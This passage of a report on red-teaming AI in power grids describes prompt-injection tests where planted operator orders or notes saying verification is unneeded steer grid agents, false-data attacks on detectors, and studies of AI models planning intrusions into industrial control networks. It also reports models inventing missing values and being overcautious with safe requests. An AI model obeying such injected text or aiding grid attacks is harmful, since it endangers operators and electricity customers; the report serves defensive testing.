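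Without the layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval, but that version had no approval step, and the actions only started forecasts or simulated the loss of a line. The test is good evidence that the layer works as designed. It is weaker evidence of how the models respond to instructions injected into documents, because only one of the 14 attack tasks hid an instruction in data that a tool returned.

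A permission check doesn't show whether an allowed command is safe for the grid at that moment. Rafy compared several checks on a simulated 14-node grid. In 500 attacked trials, a program that chose commands at random proposed 421 unsafe ones. Checking the format of these commands stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. Simulating each command before running it stopped all 421. Rafy had set the program to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time, so the figures don't measure how easily an attacker can manipulate a language model.

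The check's perfect score also depended on its using the same grid model as the scoring. When the true capacity of the lines was 20% lower than the check assumed, it accepted 30% of the unsafe commands. When load measurements were off by up to 20%, it accepted only 5.6%, partly because errors at different nodes offset each other.

Physical checks are harder to design when the grid is already in trouble. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to relieve overloaded lines on a small simulated grid in several steps. A check that accepted only actions ending all overloads at once prevented every recovery, because it blocked the necessary intermediate steps. A check that accepts any drop in the total overload is too lenient. If an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is in much greater danger.

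Zhou and colleagues' check looks at each line separately. It rejects an action that overloads another line, and it limits how far any existing overload σ can grow:

σ after ≤ max(1.05 × σ before, σ before + 0.001)

With this check, the agent recovered in all 120 attack-free episodes. In a separate test of 120 actions that concentrated the overload on one line, the check accepted none, while a check on the total accepted 43. However, an attacker who used the full 5% allowance at each of eight steps could increase an overload by almost half.

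They then attacked the agent, which used the model Qwen3-14B, in 60 episodes. Some attacks added orders from a supposed operator to its prompt, and others inserted a false statement that all readings were normal. No attack succeeded by their definition, which required either that the grid end up worse than if nobody had acted or that the system report a recovery that hadn't happened. But half of the attacks only tried to make the agent waste time. An agent that left lines overloaded without making them worse could count as withstanding such an attack, even though the delay might be dangerous on a real grid. The check also always had the true state of the grid, which a control room may not always have.

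### When the agent and the check see the same false data

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when the data are wrong. The simulated local grid has 123 nodes and 26 solar systems, some of which the operator has throttled to keep the voltage below 1.05 times its nominal value. An agent decides whether to let them produce more. An attacker falsifies the solar systems' data to make the estimated voltage too low. In a test without language models, a check that combined a simulation with bad-data detection approved 95% of the unsafe requests, because it relied on the same false estimate as the request.

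Xia's alternative takes readings from up to four customers' smart meters, which the attacker doesn't control, and adds the voltage rise that the simulation predicts. Suppose the estimated voltage is 1.020, the meter reads 1.041 and the predicted rise is 0.015. Adding the rise to the estimate gives 1.035, which is safe, but adding it to the meter reading gives 1.056, so the check rejects the request. The check can also try part of the increase and compare the result with the prediction.

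The new check lowered unsafe approvals to 3.1%, but it initially approved 87% of unsafe requests in attacks designed to defeat it. The simulation had calculated the voltage rise from the solar systems' reported output, which the attacker could still falsify. After Xia based the calculation on the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20%. The check also rejected 22% of safe requests. All of these were within 1% of the voltage limit, so the check would rarely block safe requests further from the limit.

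Xia then gave the decision to three Claude models, which had the option to read the smart meters. In some runs, a note from the company managing the solar systems said that no verification was necessary. Other runs had no attacker, but the records mistakenly listed a solar system on the wrong phase. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in a voltage violation.

| Who decided | False data | False data and note | Wrong phase in the records |
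|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |
| All three models, with Xia's check | 0 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 1 of 69 |

The models did far better than the script because they usually compared the estimate with the meters without being told to. They did this less reliably when given the note. Haiku approved two requests without reading any meter, while Sonnet read twelve meters but none where the simulation predicted the largest rise. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The models were also too cautious on safe requests without an attack, releasing only 68% to 76% of the requested solar power, compared with 96% for the script combined with Xia's check.

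In a follow-up experiment that resembled configuration transfer, Xia offered Haiku and Sonnet the check as a tool and changed only whether they had to use it. When it was voluntary, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly approved, mostly because of the phase error. The smart meters did not help catch this error because their phase labels came from the same faulty records.

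Evidence from energy systems is still limited. Xia's study is the most informative, but it used one simulated grid, one family of models and at most 29 unsafe requests per condition. It also used a false note fixed in advance, so the results don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve by rewriting the note. None of these studies attacked an assistant that a utility was using, and none connected a language model to real grid equipment.

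### Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

Language models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In tests of *Grid-Mind* (2026), an agent that studies new grid connections, the model DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool in 84% of 50 scenarios. Mylonas and colleagues' assistant made a wrong choice in 11 of 310 ordinary runs. In five of these it retrieved similar but wrong data, such as the generation forecast instead of the demand forecast, and in others it picked the wrong day or hour. When the researchers removed the control layer, the model invented values in all 30 runs in which the requested data were missing. A tester who saw such an answer only in an attacked run might wrongly blame the attacker for it.

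As in other intrusion simulations, testers can check whether the attack caused a failure by repeating the run without it, here by removing the injected sentence from the document. In the baseline of the maintenance example, 24 runs failed with the tampered order and 3 with the genuine one. Suppose 2 cases failed both times, 22 failed only with the injected sentence and 1 failed only without it. Without the second run, testers would have counted the 2 as successful attacks. The difference between 22 and 1 is strong evidence that the sentence had an effect.

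Testers can add a third run with a harmless sentence of the same length to check whether any extra text confuses the model. They can also have the injected instruction name a target that the model would be unlikely to choose by itself. If the order is about line 7 and the injected instruction says to open line 12, a request to open line 12 suggests that the model followed the injected instruction.

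*DefenseComposer* (2026) recommends recording separately whether the attacker's exact goal was met, whether the agent completed its proper task, and which tool calls changed something. A single success rate would hide two possible outcomes. An agent can refuse the attacker's instruction to open line 12 but be so distracted that it never answers the operator, or it can complete its task correctly and also carry out the attacker's instruction.

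In real operation, staff don't have a second run without the suspicious text for comparison. As Xia points out, a malicious change to a record looks the same as an accidental one. Protective checks therefore have to work in both cases. If the system stores the documents, tool results and model version behind each recommendation, investigators can later repeat the case without the suspicious text.

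### Would the operator catch it?

Many proposed safeguards end with a person approving the AI's recommendation. That person may rely too much on the AI, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

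Control-room staff might be less likely than non-experts to follow bad AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had little knowledge of the task or stake in the result. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies without bias. But an attacker can make bad advice more convincing than an ordinary error, for example by supplying a false work order that appears to confirm it.

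The energy tests did not measure how well human reviewers perform, because software played the reviewer. In Mylonas and colleagues' test, a program approved the assistant's proposals. Lee and colleagues used fixed rules to imitate a human approver, and attacks on the approval process succeeded in one to three of 14 sessions, depending on the model. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to measure whether operators notice when the assistant has used the wrong data.

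A test of the whole system would give operators a normal shift's work in a simulator. Most of the AI's advice would be good, but a few pieces would contain ordinary mistakes and a few would be bad because of injected instructions. Bad advice should be rare, since people who expect an attack every few minutes will check more carefully than they would at work. Testers would count how much bad advice the operators follow and how much good advice they reject. They would also time each decision, because a careful check is of little use if a line trips before it is finished.

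In the maintenance example, the assistant gives unsafe advice in 24% of attacked runs. If operators fail to catch a quarter of that advice and act on it, 6% of the attacks lead to an unsafe action. Testers have to measure how often operators miss unsafe advice using advice from attacked runs, since ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

The result will also depend on what data the operators see. If their screens show the same false voltages that misled the AI, even an attentive expert may agree with the AI, as the conventional check did in Xia's test. Testers could give half the operators independent meter readings and compare how much bad advice each group follows.

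## How far can the results be trusted?

Simulated attacks are convincing evidence that an AI system can fail in a particular way. They are much weaker evidence of how often a real attack would succeed, because the tester has to make assumptions about the grid, the attacker and the attacker's access. Some of these assumptions exaggerate the danger and others understate it, so a reader can't discount every result by the same amount.

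### From the simulator to the real grid

Many of the tests used a standard grid with 14 nodes and 20 lines. If one line is lost, the power has few other routes. A national grid has thousands of lines, so losing one usually matters less, but attackers have more targets and operators have more to watch. Grid size can change results a great deal. In the line-cutting tests, random attacks defeated the KAIST agent far sooner on the larger grid.

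Simulators also simplify time. Grid2Op's five-minute steps suit overloaded lines, which take minutes to heat up. But grid frequency can leave its safe range within seconds of a power plant failure, so a test in Grid2Op doesn't measure whether an agent can keep frequency stable.

Many simulations deliver every reading on time and carry out every command. Zografopoulos and colleagues argue that communications are part of the state of the grid, which they write as

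x(t) = (x_p(t), x_c(t))

Here x_p contains physical quantities such as voltages, currents and the status of protective devices, and x_c contains the condition of the computers and networks, including message delays, logins and controller settings. A test that simulates only x_p can miss an attack. For example, if an AI correctly orders a battery to relieve a line that will disconnect in 60 seconds, but an attacker delays the order by 90 seconds, the line still disconnects.

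Simulations often omit protective relays too, as was the case when Siemens gave up searching for power cuts in SPADES. Leaving them out can bias a result in either direction. If false data lead an AI to raise the voltage too far, real solar inverters may disconnect. That protects the equipment and may lower the voltage, but the grid loses the inverters' power. A simulator without protection would record a long voltage violation and no loss of supply, when the real event might be a short violation followed by a shortage.

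Hardware tests close part of this gap. They showed that the Powerwalls in SPADES couldn't adjust reactive power on command, and that ROAM's detection rate was about ten percentage points lower with real equipment than in simulation. But a hardware-in-the-loop test still connects its few real devices to a simulated grid, so that grid's simplifications can still affect the results. Testing on the full-scale grid in Idaho would avoid most of them, but the laboratory has not yet published a test of an attack on an AI there.

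A testbed with real equipment can still produce an unrealistic mix of events. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) contributes a dataset from a hardware-in-the-loop testbed for training intrusion detectors. It contains 436 attacks in 24 hours and 11 minutes, or one every three minutes and 20 seconds on average. A detector needs many examples to learn from, but most utilities see far fewer attacks, so the same detector's alarms are more likely to be false there.

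Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. If half of the test cases are attacks, 99% of its alarms are genuine, but if one case in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1% are. The detector is equally accurate in both situations, but staff would soon stop believing it in the second. A buyer should therefore ask how many false alarms a product raises per day on an ordinary network, which testers can measure without simulating any attack.

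### From the attacks tried to other attacks

Passing the test shows only that a system withstood the attackers used in it. If Tjhay and colleagues had tested their agent only against random faults and a gradient-based attack, it would have looked robust. Only the learned attacker revealed how badly the agent could fail.

Zhou and colleagues attacked their language-model agent 60 times without success, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5% for attacks of the same kind. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. More runs would narrow the range for those attacks but wouldn't measure the success rate of other kinds.

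Defences make the problem harder because an attacker can study them. Besides adversarial training, Zografopoulos and colleagues discuss gradient masking, which hides how the output responds to small changes in the input, and input transformation, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the detector sees them. All three leave a fixed model that an attacker can keep probing. An attacker has plenty of time to do this on a power grid, since state estimation runs continuously for years.

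A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows the defence. It also needs to limit the attacker's time and access, because almost any system will fail if these are unlimited, and the test then can't distinguish a good product from a bad one. The testers need to report these limits with the result.

The budget matters especially when the attacker is an AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during the attack improved its performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A defence that passes at one budget may therefore fail at ten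 times that budget, even against the same model. Testing at several budgets would show how quickly the protection weakens.

### Can a 10% change escape detection?

Two of the studies seem to contradict each other about what an attacker can change unnoticed. Tjhay and colleagues assume that state estimation can't detect changes of up to 10%. They take this figure from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which tested similar AI controllers. But Zografopoulos and colleagues report that simple changes trigger bad data detection before they reliably fool an AI detector.

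The three-meter triangle from the false-data examples shows how both can be right. The first meter's reading should equal the sum of the other two, and the check raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 0.01. These figures are again illustrative and leave out random meter errors.

| Change | Three readings | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.04, 0.06 | 0 | no |
| First reading raised by 10% | 0.11, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.0058 | no |
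| First raised, the others lowered by 10% | 0.11, 0.036, 0.054 | 0.0115 | yes |
| All raised by 10% | 0.11, 0.044, 0.066 | 0 | no |
| First replaced with zero | 0, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.0577 | yes |

The check catches some changes within the 10% limit and misses others. No single percentage can separate detectable from undetectable changes on every grid, because the outcome also depends on the load and the meters. If all the flows doubled and the threshold stayed the same, raising only the first reading by 10% would leave a residual of 0.0115 and trigger the alarm. With less accurate meters, the operator might have to set the threshold at 0.02, and every 10% change in the table would pass the check.

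Detection depends less on the size of a change to the readings than on its pattern. On the 14-node grid, *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) shifted the readings noticeably but kept them consistent with the physics of the grid, which can leave residuals too small to distinguish from normal ones. The gradient-based attack by Tjhay and colleagues moves each generation, demand and flow reading up or down separately, so nothing keeps the false readings consistent with one another.

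The attacks in the two studies also targeted different models. The August 2026 report describes attempts to hide false data from a detector, while Tjhay and colleagues tried to change a controller's decision. A controller near the boundary between two actions may switch after a change too small for any residual check to detect. The same method can therefore succeed against the controller before triggering an alarm, even if it fails against the detector.

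The attacker's entry point also matters. An attack that changes the output of state estimation bypasses the check and doesn't rely on the 10% assumption, but it does require access to the control centre's own data connection. Changing every reading at the meters would require access to many substations. Chen and colleagues restricted the attacker more tightly in their moving target tests, allowing it to alter only the sensors already used in the original attack when trying to evade the detector.

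Tjhay and colleagues did not simulate a residual check. Of their two deliberate attacks, the gradient-based one did little harm even without a check, so adding one would probably not change that result much. The learned attacker did serious harm, but it used zeros and very large numbers, which the 10% assumption doesn't cover. In the triangle, a zero leaves a residual almost six times the threshold. A very large number would also be hard to reconcile with their aim of attacks that human experts can't detect.

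Their finding that the controller makes dangerous decisions when it receives such data still stands, but how often the data would reach it is unknown. Repeating the test with bad data detection switched on would show how many false readings get through and how much harm they do. *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took a step in this direction by including physical constraints in its assessment of an AI that schedules power plants so that the grid can withstand equipment failures.

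### From one model to the whole system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most red teams focus too narrowly on the model. They trace red teaming to the Prussian army's war games and believe its original purpose was to question a plan before anyone carried it out. A team that receives a finished model and searches for harmful outputs can no longer ask whether the company should have used AI for the task.

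One proposal is to test at two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the model, and macro-level red teaming covers the system's whole life, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. For an AI that controls a microgrid's battery, a macro-level team might look for weaknesses that would not show up in the model's answers, such as a forecast that depends on a single meter, no way for staff to return to the previous version after a bad update, or no one left who knows how to run the battery by hand.

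Xia's experiments support this view, since the simulation and bad data detection failed together when both relied on the same false estimate. Testing each part with correct data would have missed this. Conversely, a controller may fail badly when tested alone but do no harm in operation, because a relay or conventional software stops its commands.

The critique also applies to the choice of attacks. Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, and that most AI experts overlook insiders. A utility could spend months protecting a forecasting model against false readings optimised to mislead it, and still leave the training data open to a former contractor whose password still works.

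Majumdar and colleagues present an argument but no experiment. They acknowledge that macro-level tests require cooperation between departments that rarely work together, and that the tools to follow a weakness from one component to another don't exist yet. They also concede that methods from conventional cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, whose answers can vary from one run to the next.

Component tests have practical advantages as well. Siemens could simulate half a million attacks on a model of a grid, which no team could do with a working control room. Component tests also allow fair comparisons, because every product faces the same grid and the same attacks. Van der Sar and colleagues credit the standardised benchmarks of the grid-operation contests with the rapid progress of AI controllers. A test of a whole control room depends on its staff, equipment and procedures, so its result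 may not apply to another utility.

Majumdar and colleagues consider the two levels complementary, and the energy tests support this view. A component test can find the false readings that do the most damage in simulation, and a system test can then show whether an attacker could deliver them and whether anyone would notice. If the system test reveals an unexpected route, such as a shared meter, testers can include it in the next round of component tests.

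### What testers publish

Utilities have good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that names the meter or line whose loss causes the most harm would help an attacker, and the utility may need years to build a second line. But other utilities may use the same AI product, and they can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend adapting the system used to report software flaws. Testers would send a standard report to a coordination centre, which would forward it to the developers and authorities that had subscribed to that type of flaw. Agreed rules and legal protection would cover testers who act in good faith. This system suits product flaws, which the vendor can correct before the details become public, better than weaknesses in a grid's layout. The attacker that Pan and colleagues trained against one agent also defeated another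 because it had learned which lines were critical, and updating the AI wouldn't change which lines are critical.

Testers can still publish a lot without helping a real attacker. They can report the simulated attacker's access and budget, the number of runs, the measure of harm and the failure rate, and leave out the names of lines and meters. So far, even this information is often missing, including the results from Mjölnir and Stormbreaker and the failure rate of SPADES.

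Selective publication can bias the published results in either direction. Researchers who invent attacks have more reason to publish when an attack works, while vendors have more reason to publish when it fails. Suppose 20 vendors each test their own product 20 times, and every product has a true failure rate of 10%. On average, two or three vendors will see no failures by luck. If only those vendors publish, customers will read only about products that never failed in testing, even though their true failure rate is 10%.

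Vendors know the model's internals and can run white-box attacks that a customer can't. But they choose the attacker, the limits and often the pass mark. If a vendor registers these choices with the customer or an independent laboratory before the first run, it can't quietly drop an unfavourable result.

### Frenos and the 90% success rate

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign model with freely available weights reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%.

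The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete attack plan. If Frenos divided these evenly among the models, each model made 252 attempts, and chance would shift a rate of 90% by only about four percentage points. The large differences between models are therefore probably real for these tasks. But Frenos hasn't named the models, so nobody else can repeat the test on them or tell whether a low score came from a lack of skill or a refusal to help.

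A model's success rate at planning attacks also doesn't measure how often they would cause a power cut. Frenos gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps towards a goal. As an invented example, suppose an attacker could carry out half of the successful plans on the real network, half of those escaped detection, and protective equipment stopped four-fifths of the undetected attacks. A planning success rate of 90% would then lead to a power cut in 4.5% of attempts. The study doesn't provide the real fractions. It also tested AI as an attacker, so it can't show whether an AI that runs part of a grid would withstand an attack.

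The rates could also be too low. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Axios that the researchers used a fairly simple harness, the software that guides a model through a task, and that a better one could have helped the models. The choice of harness can even remove the differences between models, as it did in a study by the consultancy Booz Allen described in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

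Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, a company announcement, describes Frenos's product as a platform for simulated attacks on operational technology. This interest is a reason to want to see the tasks, scoring rules and model names, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Other studies have begun to test the steps after planning. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer tested attack plans from four frontier language models against two network monitors to see whether defenders would notice. Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in its isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models achieved every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached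 the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This shows that current models can do more than plan, at least in a laboratory that the testers built themselves.

Booz Allen's earlier study shows how much that last condition can matter. All the models scored close to the maximum when the testers had planted a software flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real flaw that was new to them, in a large piece of production software. Booz Allen also reports that Anthropic's model Mythos understood this flaw well enough to exploit it. The Next Web could reconcile that with the zero only by assuming that the scoring didn't capture Mythos's understanding.

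## How does a finding become a security requirement?

When an AI system fails a simulated intrusion, the test shows that something can go wrong. To turn this into a security requirement, engineers find the cause, work out what physical harm it could cause, choose controls and set a measurable pass mark. One person takes responsibility for meeting the requirement, and the testers repeat the attack. Manufacturers and utilities already have ways to share flaws in ordinary grid equipment, but these work less well for AI because many AI flaws have no known permanent fix.

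### From a failed run to a requirement

In this fictional example, a town gets its electricity from a small gas plant and a single line that can carry 20 megawatts (MW). An RL agent sets the plant's output every five minutes. Gas is expensive, so the agent has learned to keep the line at 18 MW and use the plant only for the rest. At the evening peak, the town needs 24 MW, so the plant supplies 6 MW.

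In the simulated attack, the line's flow reading is 20% too low. The agent turns the plant down until the reading is back at 18 MW, but the line is actually carrying 22.5 MW. After 15 minutes, a relay disconnects the overloaded line. The plant is now producing only 1.5 MW, far too little for the town, and customers lose power.

The testers replay the same evening and alter one reading at a time to find the cause. Only altering the flow reading changes the agent's decision. The agent has no other measurement that would reveal the error, so retraining alone can't solve the problem. The table shows the resulting requirement.

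| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recorded failure | Flow reading 20% too low; agent cuts the plant's output from 6 to 1.5 MW |
| Cause | Agent depends on one meter, and nothing checks its commands |
| Physical consequence | Line overloads by 12.5% and disconnects; customers lose power |
| Controls | Second meter, minimum plant output, fallback when the meters disagree |
| Acceptance criterion | Flow never above 20 MW with one or both readings wrong by up to 20%; at most one unnecessary fallback in a simulated month |
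| Owner | The utility's head of grid operations |
| Retest | Same attack, then attackers who know the controls; again after any change to the model, meters, line or peak demand |

The second meter is at the other end of the line and has its own connection to the control centre. The agent uses the higher of the two readings, so a false high reading wastes gas but can't overload the line. A separate conventional controller keeps the plant at 5 MW or more during the evening peak, whatever the agent orders. If the readings differ by more than 3% at two decisions in a row, this controller withdraws the agent, sets the plant to 8 MW and alerts an operator.

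| Run | Plant output (MW) | True flow on the line (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6 | 18 | Normal operation |
| One reading 20% too low, before the repair | 1.5 | 22.5 | Line disconnects |
| Same attack, after the repair | 6, then 8 | 18, then 16 | Fallback takes over |
| One reading 3% too low | 6 | 18 | No effect |
| Both readings 20% too low | 5 | 19 | No overload, but no alarm either |

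When both readings are wrong by the same amount, the second meter and the fallback don't help, and only the minimum output prevents the overload. That minimum is safe only while the town's demand stays near 24 MW. If the peak grows to 26 MW and the plant runs at 5 MW, the line must carry 21 MW. The requirement therefore includes a retest when peak demand changes, even if the AI hasn't changed.

The acceptance criterion has to be specific, because if the requirement said only that the agent must be "robust against false data", the vendor could pass by choosing an easy test. The owner also needs the authority to withdraw the agent. In this example, one team looks after the meters, another programs the conventional controller and the vendor updates the model, so each could assume that another had arranged the retest.

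### What each kind of control can fix

| Control | Failures it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the data | False measurements, poisoned training data | Model errs on correct data; attacker controls both sources |
| Harden the model | Wrong decisions after small changes to the input | Attacks unlike those in training; missing information |
| Limit its authority | Harmful commands, whatever their cause | Harm within the limits; failure to act or to warn |
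| Monitor it | Gradual errors, repeated attempts by an attacker | Damage before anyone responds |
| Replace it with a fallback | Failure or withdrawal of the AI | Failures that nobody notices; higher costs |

Hardening a model, for example through adversarial training, works best when the model has enough information to make the right decision but has learned to use it badly. Protecting the data helps when the information is wrong. Stopping an attack may require both, because an agent that receives two good readings can still ignore one.

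Engineers can limit an AI's authority without knowing why it gave a harmful order. The dispatch network that converted every answer into a permissible schedule stayed within its limits even after poisoning. But the limits must match the real grid. Rafy's check accepted 30% of unsafe commands when the lines' real capacity was 20% below the value it used. Limits on commands also can't stop an assistant from hiding an important alarm, because there is no command to block.

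Engineers should also check whether two controls can fail for the same reason, as the simulation and bad data detection did in Xia's experiments. In the town, a third meter that used the same data connection as the first would add little protection against an attacker on that connection.

### Running the grid without its AI

Saman Zonouz argues that "the right frame is resilience" and calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid". According to Georgia Tech, he warns that some AI tools meant to secure a system can give attackers new ways to target the grid. A utility that only adds more AI defences therefore also adds more systems that can fail. A safe fallback limits the harm whichever system fails.

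The fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. In the town, the plant falls back to a fixed output of 8 MW, which requires neither flow reading, and a simple comparison triggers the switch without AI. Where voltage or frequency is at risk, the switch must be automatic because an operator would be too slow.

An attacker may also trigger the fallback on purpose. Here, altering one reading by 4% is enough. The plant then produces 2 MW more than usual, adding 8 MWh of gas-fired electricity over a four-hour evening, which the utility can tolerate. If the fallback disconnected customers instead, a very small change to one reading would cut off their power. An operator should restore the agent only after finding out which meter is wrong, because restoring it automatically would let the attacker repeatedly raise and lower the plant's output.

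The main objection to this approach is its cost. Companies buy AI partly to use their lines more fully and to save staff time, but a fallback needs spare capacity and people who can still run the grid by hand. Suppose the town's utility trusts the agent and lets demand grow to 30 MW without enlarging the line or changing the fallback. With the plant at 8 MW, the line would have to carry 22 MW, so the fallback itself would overload it. Testers can detect this problem by withdrawing the AI without warning on a simulated peak evening, with no attack.

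Zonouz helped plan a workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 and 27 October 2026 and was due to lead its session on cybersecurity and resilience. The workshop agenda in the National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* included a discussion of whether AI agents can realistically be expected to run the grid autonomously. The organisers promised written proceedings, but no outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026.

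### Idaho's advice to designers, regulators and operators

In their 2022 study of AI for small reactors, Spirito and colleagues assigned countermeasures to the people who design, regulate and operate the plants.

The study advises designers to track every model from design to testing, restrict access to it and keep an audit log. Designers should also check the open-source software used in training and whether the training data has changed since the last inspection. After delivery, they should give operators examples of possible attacks and explain how to protect the model's inputs and outputs. The study suggests defending against Trojans by regularly replacing models with retrained versions and filtering their inputs. It also recommends a permanent team that studies ways to subvert models. Several vendors could share a team that includes experts from regulators and operators.

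Regulators first need training in data science so that their inspectors can judge these systems. The study recommends checkpoints during a model's design, validation and introduction, and periodic audits. Regulators could require companies to protect training data as security-related information and to keep a model's outputs for the lifetime of the plant, so that investigators could look for when the model's behaviour changed. The study also recommends that regulators track what attackers can do and add attacks on models to their incident databases.

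Operators should take each known attack, work out which controls would make it very unlikely to succeed, and compare these with the controls they already have. The missing controls become a list of security improvements. Operators should also prepare for incidents by deciding how to handle alarms from an AI and how to examine a model that behaves strangely. A separate model trained to recognise evasion attacks could alert staff to an attempt even if the main model answered correctly.

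This advice assigns tasks to the right people, but it sets no pass marks, and Spirito and colleagues did not test whether the measures worked together. Some of the measures are weaker than they seem. One is to check for an unusual pattern of wrong predictions, which Spirito and colleagues expect from a model with a Trojan. But a Trojan like the one in their own experiments could pass this check until the attacker used the trigger. Later tests by Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on a separate attack detector, since a persistent attacker can learn to evade it. The recommendations focus on preventing and detecting attacks and give little detail on how to run a reactor without its AI.

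### How CyTRICS passes on flaws in equipment

The United States has an established way to get laboratory findings about conventional equipment to utilities. Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS) is a government programme that tests hardware, software and firmware (the software built into a device). The Department of Energy's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)* dates the idea for the programme to 2018 and the start of regular operation to 2021. As of December 2025, six organisations were taking part, including the manufacturer GE Vernova, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Strengthens Energy Sector Cybersecurity Through Expanded GE Vernova Collaboration* (2025).

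The CyTRICS programme prioritises components that are widespread, important to grid operation and relevant to national security. Before a test, the manufacturer or utility signs an agreement that sets the scope and the procedure for disclosing flaws. Six national laboratories use the same test process and report format. According to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems*, the laboratories share their findings with the manufacturer so that it can develop a remedy, and they alert the companies that use the component. In a presentation for utilities, CyTRICS also advises them on how to reduce the risk while they wait for a patch.

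A database lists the parts in each product, so if a flaw turns up in one part, the laboratories can look for other products that use it. These parts lists are hard to collect. The presentation describes an experiment in which the utility Southern Company requested them for 38 devices in one substation. About 60% of the 17 vendors couldn't provide them. Obtaining the lists took 60 days and dozens of meetings, and several were out of date.

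The protective relays in GE's Universal Relay family show how a test can change a product. CISA's *GE UR family* credits CyTRICS and three companies with reporting flaws in these relays. An attacker could use the flaws to restart a relay, put it out of service or gain privileged access. The most serious flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and CyTRICS lists it among its own discoveries. Relays with the basic security option had a service mode that users couldn't turn off.

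PortSwigger reports that Verve Industrial, one of the companies, sent GE its findings in July 2020 and that GE released corrected firmware on 24 December. CISA published its advisory on 16 March 2021, according to *GE UR Family (Update A)* (2021), so customers had almost three months to install the new firmware before the details were public. For customers who couldn't update immediately, the advisory recommended firewalls, restricted access and monitoring.

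No comparable case appears to be public for AI. The published accounts of SPADES, Mjölnir, Stormbreaker and TAIGR don't mention a specification or purchase that changed because of a simulated attack on an AI. One may still exist, since utilities rarely publish their contracts. A finding can enter a purchase through the contract. Under the supply chain principles in the CyTRICS presentation, buyers should put testing requirements into their contracts if they are able and willing to enforce them. For the town's agent, the contract could include the acceptance criterion and give the utility the right to repeat the attack after every update.

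### How far this suits AI

Several parts of CyTRICS would transfer well to AI, including the agreement before the test, the common report format and the alerts to users. Idaho National Laboratory presumably modelled TAIGR on it for this reason. A list of components could also name the pretrained model and training data behind a product, which would help utilities learn whether they share a weakness.

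Two relays with the same firmware and settings should behave alike, but two copies of an AI product may not, because a utility may retrain its copy on local data or connect it to different tools. A flaw that testers find in one control room may be absent from another, and a clean result in one may not hold in the other. A report on an AI flaw therefore has to describe the model's version, data, tools and permissions, and each utility has to repeat at least part of the test.

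Flaws in AI may also need a different remedy from flaws in ordinary software, which programmers can often correct with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues argue that many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known fix. For more than a decade, for example, researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress in defending against them.

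Conventional computing has a few flaws of this kind. One is Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Another is the insecurity of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet and is too widespread to replace. Engineers respond by patching systems against known attacks, making new attacks harder and adding further layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also see an opportunity to choose safer designs, because AI systems don't yet depend on insecure ones that are too entrenched to replace. But they think regulation or incentives may be necessary to make companies do so.

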